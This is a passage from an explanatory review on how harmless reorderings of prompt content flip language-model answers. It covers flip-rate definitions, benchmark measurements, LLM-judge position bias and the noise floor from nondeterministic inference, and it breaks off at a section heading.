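# Irrelevant-ordering regressions in language models: harmless prompt changes that flip answers, and their use as controls

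## What counts as a harmless change and what counts as a flip

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because a script can mark the answers. For most questions, the order of the options carries no information. A radiator gives off heat whether "heat" is listed first or last. But models sometimes choose a different option when only the order has changed. This is a fault in itself, and it also matters for other experiments, because anyone who edits a prompt to see how the answers change needs to know how much they would have changed after a harmless edit, such as reordering the options.

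### From the prompt to a recorded answer

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used a single multiple-choice template for 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The template starts with "Question:" and the question, then lists each option on its own line after a letter and a full stop, and ends with "Answer:". A always labels the first option, so reordering moves the option texts but leaves the letters in place. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) shuffled the options in the same way in MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects with four options per question.

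Given the prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into positive numbers that sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the version with a temperature $T$, which divides every score $z_i$ before the conversion:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between the candidates' probabilities, and a high one narrows them, but the ranking stays the same. Two options with probabilities 0.56 and 0.44 at $T = 1$ would have 0.62 and 0.38 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.53 and 0.47 at $T = 2$. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) states formally that at $T = 0$ all the probability collapses onto the top token. The program then takes that token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, it draws a token at random.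 Two draws at $T = 1$ from the 0.56/0.44 pair would disagree about half the time even with an unchanged prompt. For this reason, most careful work on option order avoids sampling or measures its contribution separately.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as the model's answer. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), one of the most common methods is to take the option letter with the highest probability as the next token. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that researchers once needed a method like this, which requires no generated text, because models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free completions could not be interpreted.

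*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the letter method can fail with instruction-tuned models. The reply may open with something like "I believe", so the letter scores are for a token the model would not have written at that point. Or the reply may open with a valid letter used as a word, so that "A radiator gives off heat" would count as a choice of option A. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token answers with text answers and found that the first token badly misrepresented the text answers of instruction-tuned models and showed a stronger preference for particular options. A flip rate measured on letter probabilities may therefore differ from the flip rate a user of the same model would see.

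Reading the generated text instead requires a rule for finding the answer in it. The evaluation protocol of *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instructs a separate model to extract the final choice from the reply without solving the question, and reserves two extra codes for replies with no clear answer and replies with several conflicting ones. Extraction is harder when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows several extraction rules applied to the same output. One rule picked up an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and another returned the text of an option where the scorer needed a letter. If an extraction rule is fragile, a reordering can change the wording of a reply and cause an extraction error that is counted as a flip, even though the model's answer is the same. Ok and colleagues keep an item only if it has a usable answer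 under every ordering, which partly guards against this.

### One question in four orders

Ok and colleagues print in full one item from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The benchmark publishes the options in the order heat, light, solar, electrical, which is called the canonical order. They gave the item to Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, four times. Each time, they moved the last option to the top and the others down one line. This is called a cyclic rotation, and over the four orderings each option occupies each position once.

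| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Letter returned | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat |
| Rotated by 1 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
| Rotated by 2 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| Rotated by 3 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

The model returned A under all four orderings. A script that compared letters would report perfect consistency, even though the model had given four different answers to one question, three of them wrong. If a model instead chose heat every time, it would return A, B, C and D, and the same script would wrongly report a changed answer at every step.

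The letter a model returns has to be converted back to the option it labels before flips are counted. If the options, in canonical order, and the positions are both numbered from 0, rotation $s$ shows option $j$ of $K$ at position $(j + s) \bmod K$, so a model that returns position $r$ has chosen option $(r - s) \bmod K$. For example, with four options, position 0 under rotation 1 gives $-1 \bmod 4 = 3$, which is "electrical".

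In the three rotated orderings, all of which the model answered wrongly, the correct answer, "heat", received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability on the four letters, while the option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Each pair sums to one, so the other two options received almost nothing. A benchmark run in canonical order would give the model full credit for the item, because that order puts "heat" at A. Averaged over the four orderings, the model's score on the item is one quarter.

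### Harmless changes, flips and the flip rate

A harmless change is an edit to a prompt that leaves the correct answer and the evidence for it unchanged. The main example is reordering the options, but replacing the option letters with other symbols can also qualify, as can adding stray spaces, one of the edits in the testing tool *LLMORPH* (2026). Whether an edit is harmless depends on the item. Rotating the options is harmless for the radiator question, but not for a question whose last option is "all of the above".

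Gupta and colleagues expect stable answers because a test-taker who knows the right answer should pick it whether it is labeled A or C, while someone who is guessing has no such reason to be consistent. They also argue that models should vary less than human test-takers, and perhaps not at all, because models don't tire or lose concentration. That standard seems fair for items where the model strongly favors the right answer, but harsh for items where it scores two options almost equally.

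A flip is a change in the content of the chosen answer between two presentations of the same item. The flip rate is the share of items whose chosen content differs anywhere across a stated set of orderings. In the notation of Ok and colleagues, with $N$ items and $z_q(\pi)$ for the content chosen on item $q$ under ordering $\pi$,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{q : z_q(\pi) \text{ is not the same for all } \pi \in S\}\bigr|$$

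where $S$ is the set of orderings. The set matters a good deal. Adding orderings to it can only add flips, since an item that has already changed once stays on the list. Four options allow 24 orderings, of which rotation uses four. Where Ok and colleagues ran all 24 (eight of their models, on four benchmarks), the mean flip rate was 37.7% over the rotations and 47.2% over the full set. A comparison of just two orderings gives a lower figure again, or at best an equal one, if both belong to the larger set. A flip rate quoted without its orderings is close to meaningless.

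The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so an item that moves from one wrong option to another has flipped, and an item that stays on the same wrong option (a stable-wrong item) has not. This makes the flip rate different from measures based on accuracy. Gupta and colleagues, for example, report how often a model is right both in the original order and in a shuffled one. A stable-wrong item lowers their figure just as much as an item that moves between two wrong options. Plain accuracy can hide flips altogether. If ten items go from right to wrong after a shuffle and ten others go from wrong to right, the score stays the same.

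The definition also assumes that the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Ok and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their open-weight models, which they decode greedily. They analyse three commercial models separately because those could answer a repeated prompt differently.

### The same idea in software testing

Programmers tested software by making harmless changes to its input before language models existed. Ordinary testing needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking outputs against each other instead. One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations, where swapping two equations must not change the solution. Their faulty program solves a system of three equations correctly, but reports that no solution exists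 when the second and third equations are swapped. The bug was there from the start, but the original order didn't trigger it. The radiator item is much the same kind of case.

They pair this with a second check that anticipates the problem of letters and contents in multiple-choice questions. Swapping two columns of coefficients renames two unknowns, so the corresponding numbers in the solution must also swap, and an unchanged output would generally be wrong. The answers before and after the edit should match once the renaming is taken into account. For multiple-choice questions, this means translating each chosen letter back to its content before comparing answers.

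In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models with a testing toolkit named CheckList. Its invariance test applies an edit that should preserve the label and requires the same prediction afterwards. For example, they changed place names in tweets to airlines ("Cuba" to "Canada") and expected the sentiment rating to stay the same. Google's commercial sentiment service, which they tested in November 2019, failed 20.8% of these cases. Another test changes only the order of two questions, which a model must classify as duplicates or not. BERT and RoBERTa, early language models adapted to that task, changed their answer in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases. CheckList also contains a directional test, in which the edit should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint should not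 make its rating more positive. Neither kind of test needs an answer key, so both can run on unlabelled text.

Whether a change is harmless can depend on what the model outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates an invariance test with the sentences "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which are expected to receive the same sentiment label. That expectation is right if the label is just positive or negative. If the model returns a score, it should score the second sentence higher, but the test would count that as a failure.

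In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from the literature, implemented 36 and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of cases on average. The team read 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was the edit itself. For example, a routine for adding spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question one that few readers could answer. Reordering options avoids most of these problems because every word stays intact and a script can compare the choices exactly, but the items still need to be checked.

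Passing an invariance test is also weak evidence of correctness, because the test detects instability, and a model that repeats the same mistake under every edit still passes. In roughly 27% of the test groups in that trial, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong.

### Two senses of "regression"

In software engineering, a regression is something that worked before an update and no longer does. To catch regressions, engineers run the same test, called a regression test, on the old and new versions. When language models are tested this way, the prompt stays the same and the model changes. An item that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly is a negative flip.

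People also use "regression" more loosely for an answer that is right under one ordering and wrong under another. Here the model stays the same and the prompt changes, as when Phi-3-mini regresses on the radiator question. A model can regress in one sense but not the other. For example, a new version could match its predecessor on every item in canonical order and still lose more of its correct answers than the predecessor does when the options rotate. A flip between two wrong options isn't a regression in the looser sense, because neither answer was right.

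"Irrelevant-ordering regression" describes these failures but is not an established term. Researchers on multiple-choice testing mostly use "order sensitivity" when they count changed answers and "selection bias" when they study a preference for particular letters. Software testers call these failures violations of metamorphic relations.

Cho and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two senses. A team would run the same harmless edits after each change to a model's training, prompt or architecture, and raise an alarm if the failure rate rose significantly. The harmless edits would then serve as a test in which every flip is a small failure and the ideal rate is zero.

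Harmless changes also serve as controls, in which case their flip rate is a baseline for judging other effects rather than a measure of the model's quality. Suppose a researcher adds a line to 100 prompts in which the user favours option C, and 15 answers change. If merely reordering the options changes 12 answers, much of the apparent influence of the user's opinion may be ordinary instability. To find out, the researcher needs a matched control, a prompt identical to the test prompt except for the opinion. Gupta and colleagues use shuffling for a related purpose, to separate knowledge from luck. A blind guesser gets a four-option item right one time in four, but gets it right in two independently shuffled versions only one time in sixteen.

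## How often models change their answers when only the order changes

### Early measurements on multiple-choice tests

Between August and October 2023, three teams measured how far a new option order could move a language model's score. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They used the answer key to look for the orders that helped and hurt each model most. On abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 scored 57% in the published order, 27% with the worst orders and 80% with the best. The gap between best and worst is the share of questions that a model gets right in one order and wrong in another. On three-option logic puzzles, this gap was 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT. GPT-4 had the smaller gap on all five question sets, an early sign that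 stronger models flip less. The gap remained large when worked examples were added to the prompt.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. Meta's open-weight LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% in the published order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). It led LLaMA-30B by 14 points in the published order, but LLaMA-30B outscored it when the answers were at A. Real benchmarks spread the correct answers over the letters, so ordinary scores don't vary this much. The experiment detects only an overall lean towards some letters or positions, so a model whose answers changed often but in no particular direction would score about the same at all four letters.

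Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a much stricter test in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, giving a model credit for an item only if it answered correctly in every possible order. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 64.8% to 40.4% on MMLU, and Llama-2-7B from 40.9% to 6.2%. The team stressed that many models fell below chance, but the 25% they used as chance applies to a single attempt, whereas a model had to be right in all 24 orders of the four options. The result on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, is easier to interpret because two options have only two orders. Llama-2-7B fell from 61.8% to 8.2%, so it must have returned the same letter in both orders on the 53.6% of items that make up the difference.

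In 2024, Gupta and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with a milder measure, which gave credit only if a model answered correctly both in the published order and after a shuffle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct's from 51.7% to 38.0%. All ten scores fell, but requiring a second right answer can't raise a score, so only the size of each drop is informative. The drops were larger in subjects that require problem solving, such as high school mathematics. Shuffling may also have made some of those questions harder, because more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as rising numbers, which a shuffle destroys.

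Three of these studies tested Llama-2-70B on MMLU, which shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Study | Condition for credit | Published order | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Right answer, with every correct option at one letter | 64.0% | 61.5% to 68.6%, depending on the letter |
| Gupta and colleagues | Right in the published order and after a shuffle | 69.0% | 58.8% |
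| Zong and colleagues | Right in every order | 64.7% | 33.2% |

The prompts also differed (Gupta and colleagues included five worked examples), but most of the spread comes from what each team counted. As a result, the model looks fairly robust in the first row and very unreliable in the last.

In later models, both the size of the effect and the direction of the letter preferences changed. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the answer-moving experiment on questions about teaching. Earlier work had reported a preference for A, but some of the newer models avoided D. The scores averaged over the four positions were very close to those from an ordinary run, because the benchmark already spreads its correct answers about evenly across them.

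### Facet-Probe: five kinds of order, 18 models

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) examined more than the order of answer options. Their audit, Facet-Probe, tested 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, between 4 and 25 May 2026. Six were commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and twelve were open-weight models with 0.8 to 38 billion parameters. The audit used 70 to 200 items from each of 12 datasets and took more than 400,000 trials.

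For each item, the team drew six random orderings and gave the same six to every model. Depending on the dataset, they reordered the answer options, the passages of evidence in the prompt, the documents in a ranked search result, a set of images, or a mixed sequence of text and images. For options and images, a script compared the content of the model's choices, and for passages and documents it compared the short written answers. Answers about the mixed sequences were often a paragraph long, so another model judged whether the six agreed.

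These are the flip rates for six of the models and the average over all 18:

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 40% | 27% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
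| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

Every model tested changed some of its answers. When only the order of the options changed, closed models changed their answers on 9% to 23% of items and open models on 27% to 79%. Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest mean rate across the five kinds of order change, at 13.4%.

A model that rarely changes its answers when the options are reordered may still change them often when something else is reordered. ChatGPT 5.5 was the most consistent model when the options were reordered, but it changed its answer on 26% of items when the documents were reordered. That is more than twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.7 and higher than the 19% for InternVL3.5 8B, a small open model. This matters for systems that search for documents and pass them to a model, because the search software sets the order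 and the user usually doesn't see it.

The rates also depend heavily on the questions. In baseline runs for a test of possible remedies, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 6% of items in CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), 10% in MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 29% in MathVision (mathematics with pictures) when only the options were reordered. A single option-order flip rate for a model is therefore an average over the questions the researchers picked.

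The table ranks models only roughly. The team tested six of the 120 possible orderings of five options, so the rates are lower bounds. With 150 items, the uncertainty was about eight percentage points either way, so the differences between the best models may be due to chance. The mixed column is even less certain, because the judging model overstated the flip rate by 5 to 11 points on short-answer questions, where the team could check it directly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's services also didn't allow a temperature setting of zero, so some of those models' flips may be random variation. The team's main check for this was to send the identical prompt repeatedly, but they did so only with the two Gemini models at temperature zero. For the image column, the team first removed items that refer to an image by its position.

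### Where order made no difference

Paruchuri and colleagues also report two cases in which reordering had almost no effect, both with the two Gemini models. In one, they reordered the prompt's descriptions of tools, which are outside programs that a model can call, such as a calendar or a calculator. When the request made clear which tool was needed, none of 200 items flipped, and the models chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time. But on a harder set of requests, 52% of items flipped for Gemini-Pro and 55% for Gemini-Flash.

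The other case concerned worked examples placed before the question. Reordering them changed the result on at most 0.5% of items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but on 32% to 54% of items in programming tasks. The team's explanation is that a mathematics problem has one correct answer, while many different programs can solve the same task, so the order of the examples can change which acceptable program the model writes. If that is right, some of the programming flips are harmless differences in style.

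Both null results come from tasks with a clear answer that the models nearly always found, and neither held on other tasks. They are good evidence that order doesn't always matter, but not that models' answers are independent of the order of tool descriptions or worked examples.

### Capability and flip rate

More capable models flipped less. Paruchuri and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each language model's ability and each item's difficulty from the right and wrong answers. Across the 18 language models, the Spearman correlation between ability and mean flip rate was about −0.95. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that ranking the models from most to least able gave the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest flip rate.

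The team treats this figure as a description of their 18 models, not a general law, for two reasons. The models are not independent cases, because many share training data, architecture or a provider (five belong to the Qwen3.5-VL family). The ability scores and flip rates are not independent either, because both come from the same answers.

Accuracy also limits how many items can flip. Only one option is correct, so an item that flips must be wrong in at least one order. The number of flipping items therefore can't exceed the total number of wrong answers across all orders. A model that is right 95% of the time over six orderings averages 0.3 wrong answers per item, so at most 30% of its items can flip. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 6%. Ok and colleagues call this kind of limit the flip cap. Because of it, some of the correlation would appear even if capable models made fewer mistakes but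 were no more resistant to reordering.

Comparing sizes within a family is slightly cleaner. Averaged over four of the five kinds of order, the flip rate of the Qwen3.5-VL models fell from 57% at 0.8 billion parameters to 29% at 27 billion. The rate for the InternVL3.5 family fell only from 37% to 32% between 4 and 14 billion parameters, then rose to 33% at 38 billion. But the team compressed the weights of the largest Qwen model to four bits to fit it on one graphics card, and ran the smaller ones at 16 bits. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) suggests that such compression can add flips. On questions where a 1.7-billion-parameter model clearly favoured one answer at 16 bits, its answers differed between 2% of pairs of orders at 16 bits and 17% at four bits. The effect was even larger in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so it may be small at 27 billion. If anything, the largest Qwen model would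 probably have flipped less without compression.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they flipped. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models for a confidence between 0 and 1 on a set of difficult medical questions, then compared the implied doubt (1 minus the confidence) with the flip rate. The flip rate was higher than the doubt for all seven, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since a confidence of 0.9 refers to one answer and the flip rate covers answers in six orders. A model with an independent 10% chance of error in each order would flip on about 47% of items without being overconfident. The 9-point gap may therefore mean very little, though the 62-point gap is hard to explain this way.

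### Models released after May 2026

Much of the evidence on newer models concerns typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. This makes them fast and cheap to run. Most are ordinary language models retrained for this purpose.

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested such models on an image task with the answer classes in three random orders. The open-weight decision models changed their answer across the three orders on 20% to 34% of samples, and the base language models did so on 43% to 45%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a strong position bias and scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in the original order than on average after shuffling. The original order may have appeared in its training data, or may happen to suit its position bias.

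*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swapped two answer options in BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The decision model Jev changed its answer on 1% of items, Clef on 5% to 10% and Laya on 22% to 33%, depending on the category of question. In one case Laya gave "poor people" a probability of 0.83 when that option was at A, and "rich people" 0.84 after the swap. Jev almost always declined to choose either group, so it had few choices that could flip, while Laya almost never declined. A low flip rate alone can't distinguish a model that recognises when a question has no good answer from one that gives the same safe reply to everything.

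The same work found, surprisingly, that an ordinary language model with nine billion parameters changed its answers more often when it reasoned first. It flipped on 40% to 67% of items with reasoning turned on and 18% to 27% with it turned off.

The flip rate can also rise with the number of options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) increased the number from 2 to 20 and compared the original order with a single shuffle. Even with a method that reduces order effects, the flip rate rose from 0.3% to 10.3% in one model and from 0.7% to 11.3% in another. It is therefore misleading to compare flip rates on yes/no questions with those on ten-option questions, even if the model and the number of orderings are the same.

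### Two answers in front of a model acting as judge

Developers often use one language model to grade others. In the simplest setup, the grading model compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. Swapping the order of the answers should not change the verdict. When it does, the winner depends on which answer came first.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff compared older and newer judges on 439 pairs of answers. Their prompt told every judge to ignore the order. They counted the verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was 37 per 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. It was no more than 6 for any of the five language models from 2026 (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1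 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5). This is the clearest evidence that newer models have largely overcome one kind of order effect.

All eight typed decision models in the study still had a position bias, with an excess of 8 for Jev and up to 24 for Tev1, although several of them derive from recent language models. The design can't establish whether the retraining, the form of the request or the missing written explanation brought the bias back. A model with a small excess can still be inconsistent. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 of 100 verdicts when it received the same prompt again, so a user who swaps two answers will see more changes than the excess suggests.

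Other recent judges do worse. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared verdicts on text summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored the second position much less strongly, choosing it in both orders on 68 pairs and the first position on 38. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lukassen and colleagues, who used different material, but they make it risky to assume that a recent model has no position bias.

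Swapping the order of two answers can still help identify a judge's less reliable verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) checked the verdicts of four judges against known correct answers. When the swap didn't change the verdict, the judges were right on 60% to 69% of pairs. When it did, they were right in the first order on 47% to 51%. That second range is close to 50%, as expected, because a judge that picks a different answer in each order is right in exactly one of them. But about a third of the unchanged verdicts were wrong in both orders.

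### The order of premises in a reasoning problem

A logical conclusion doesn't depend on the order of its premises. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models did best when the premises followed the order of the reasoning steps. When solving a problem required going back and forth through the text, performance dropped by more than 30%. The effect also appeared on R-GSM, a benchmark of math word problems introduced in the paper. People also prefer orderly premises, but the models were much more sensitive to order.

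Reordering can also reduce some errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on problems that, according to a psychological theory, lead people into particular fallacies. Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced those fallacies in most of the models. People show a similar effect.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) provides weak evidence that newer models cope better with badly ordered premises. Its prompts described a line of 4 to 1,024 people with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether one of the two people at the ends was in front of the other. Reshuffling the sentences and the list of names changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and their smaller versions by at most 1.4 points. However, the sentences were already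 in random order before the reshuffle, whereas the 2024 work compared a helpful order with unhelpful ones. A single sentence can also be enough to answer a question about the ends of the line, which makes the order of the rest less important.

Rewording had a larger effect than reshuffling. When Jiang and Zhai also turned the sentences around ("Bob is behind Amy"), GPT-4.1 lost a further 9.1 points and GPT-5 a further 11.2. Unlike in the BBQ test, reasoning before the answer helped a great deal. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to the original and the reworded, reshuffled version in 79.2% of pairs. With high reasoning effort, it did so in 99.4%, but in a separate test on problems with 2,048 people, that fell to 67%.

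### How a stable score can hide many flips

The small changes in accuracy that Jiang and Zhai found don't establish that few answers changed. Suppose a reordering turns $L$ correct answers into wrong ones, turns $G$ wrong answers into correct ones, and moves $W$ answers from one wrong option to another. With $N$ items,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G - L}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{G + L + W}{N}$$

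Gains and losses cancel in the first expression and add up in the second. It follows, as Ok and colleagues state for rotations, that the accuracies under any two rotations can differ by no more than the flip rate. A large difference in accuracy therefore proves that many answers flipped, but many can also flip when the accuracies are equal. For this reason, *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), which uses questions about videos, reports both the flip rate over ten orderings and the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

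GPT-5-mini provides a good example. Jiang and Zhai gave it 1,800 pairs of questions about people in a line, each pair consisting of the original text and the reworded, reshuffled version. It scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the new versions. Their percentages and counts imply this breakdown:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 982 | 278 |
| **Original wrong** | 314 | 226 |

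With the new versions, 314 wrong answers became right and 278 right answers became wrong, a net gain of 36, or two percentage points. The difference was not significant under McNemar's test, which compares only these two counts. Yet 592 answers changed, almost a third of the total. Every question had only two possible answers, so every change was between right and wrong, and $W$ is zero.

Someone comparing models on a leaderboard could reasonably ignore these changes, since the average is about the same either way, but they matter to someone asking a single question, because its wording and order may decide the answer. However, the models in this test ran with their providers' default sampling settings, so some of the 592 changes would probably have happened even if the two prompts had been identical.

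## Repeating the identical prompt to measure the noise floor

To estimate how many of GPT-5-mini's 592 changed answers were due to random variation, Jiang and Zhai would have had to send each unchanged prompt again and count the answers that differed. The share that differ is the noise floor, and a flip rate across orderings is hard to interpret without it. If 12% of answers change when the options move, the order may have caused nearly all of those changes or none of them.

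### Why an unchanged prompt can give different answers

The obvious reason a model's answers to an identical prompt differ is sampling, the random draw of each token at temperatures above zero. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but many commercial services still return different answers from run to run.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to produce each token's score. Adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the score, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one ranks first.

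*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the additions can happen in a different order the second time. Services process many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which the user can neither see nor control. *The Token Not Taken* explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give a user different results, because the same prompt lands in a different batch each time. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that changing batch sizes are the main reason nearly all such services vary, whatever type of processor they use.

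When the company sent one prompt 1,000 times, standard software produced 80 distinct texts. With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment compared whole texts, so it doesn't give a flip rate for multiple-choice answers, which would probably be much lower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. Researchers who run a model themselves can therefore remove most of this variation, but users of a commercial service usually have to measure it.

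The variation mainly affects close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. Phi-3-mini's probabilities for its top two options in the rotated versions of the radiator question fall in this range. Reordering probably flips such items most easily too, so noise and order effects tend to appear on the same items and are easy to confuse.

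Small differences between replies can grow larger when the replies are long. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) records the position at which two replies to the same question first differ. After that position, the model is continuing two different texts, so one changed token early in its reasoning can lead to a different final answer.

Commercial models can also change between calls. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. If a researcher sends all the repeated prompts one week and all the reordered prompts the next, an update in between could look like an order effect. Alternating repeated and reordered prompts avoids this.

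### Six identical calls against six orderings

The Facet-Probe audit, which tested 18 models, includes a control for this variation. Paruchuri and colleagues sent each item six times in canonical order and compared the result with the flip rate over six different orderings. They then subtracted one from the other:

$$\text{ordering excess} = \text{flip rate over six orderings} - \text{flip rate over six identical calls}$$

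They ran this control at temperature zero with two models, Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3. These are the results for MedFrameQA, where they reordered medical images, and MedXpertQA, where they reordered passages of evidence for difficult medical questions:

| Dataset and model | Six identical calls | Six orderings | Ordering excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
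| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

When the answer options were reordered on MMLU-Pro, the excess made up about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. In three of the four rows above, it made up less than half. Gemini-Flash's 21% flip rate on MedXpertQA, taken alone, would greatly overstate the effect of order, since the model flipped on 15% of items with an identical prompt.

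The team calls the excess substantial, which seems fair for Gemini-Pro but too strong for Gemini-Flash. Gemini-Flash's excess is about eight items out of 195 on MedFrameQA and about nine out of 150 on MedXpertQA, and the team gives no margin of error for the differences. Still, the excess was positive for both models on all three datasets, which would be surprising if order had no effect.

The excess also doesn't show which flips the new order caused. An item that flipped in both sets of calls might have changed because of the order or because of noise.

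### Why the number of calls has to match

More calls give random variation more chances to produce a flip, so the control needs as many calls as the test. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on each call there is a 2% chance that the model departs from its usual one, whatever the order. All $n$ calls agree if none of them departs or if all of them do, so the chance of a flip is

$$1 - 0.98^n - 0.02^n$$

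Noise alone produces a flip rate of 3.9% for two calls and 11.4% for six. A researcher who compared six orderings with two identical calls would therefore report an ordering excess of 7.5 points for a model that order doesn't affect. With all 24 orderings of four options, the flip rate from noise would be 38%.

The researcher has to make all six identical calls, because the six-call figure can't be calculated from two. That figure also depends on how the noise is spread over the items. Suppose instead that the model picks at random on 7.84% of items and always gives the same answer on the rest. Two calls would again disagree on 3.9% of items, but six calls would disagree on only 7.6%. Noise is concentrated on close decisions, so real models probably fall between these two cases.

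### Why subtraction fails at higher temperatures

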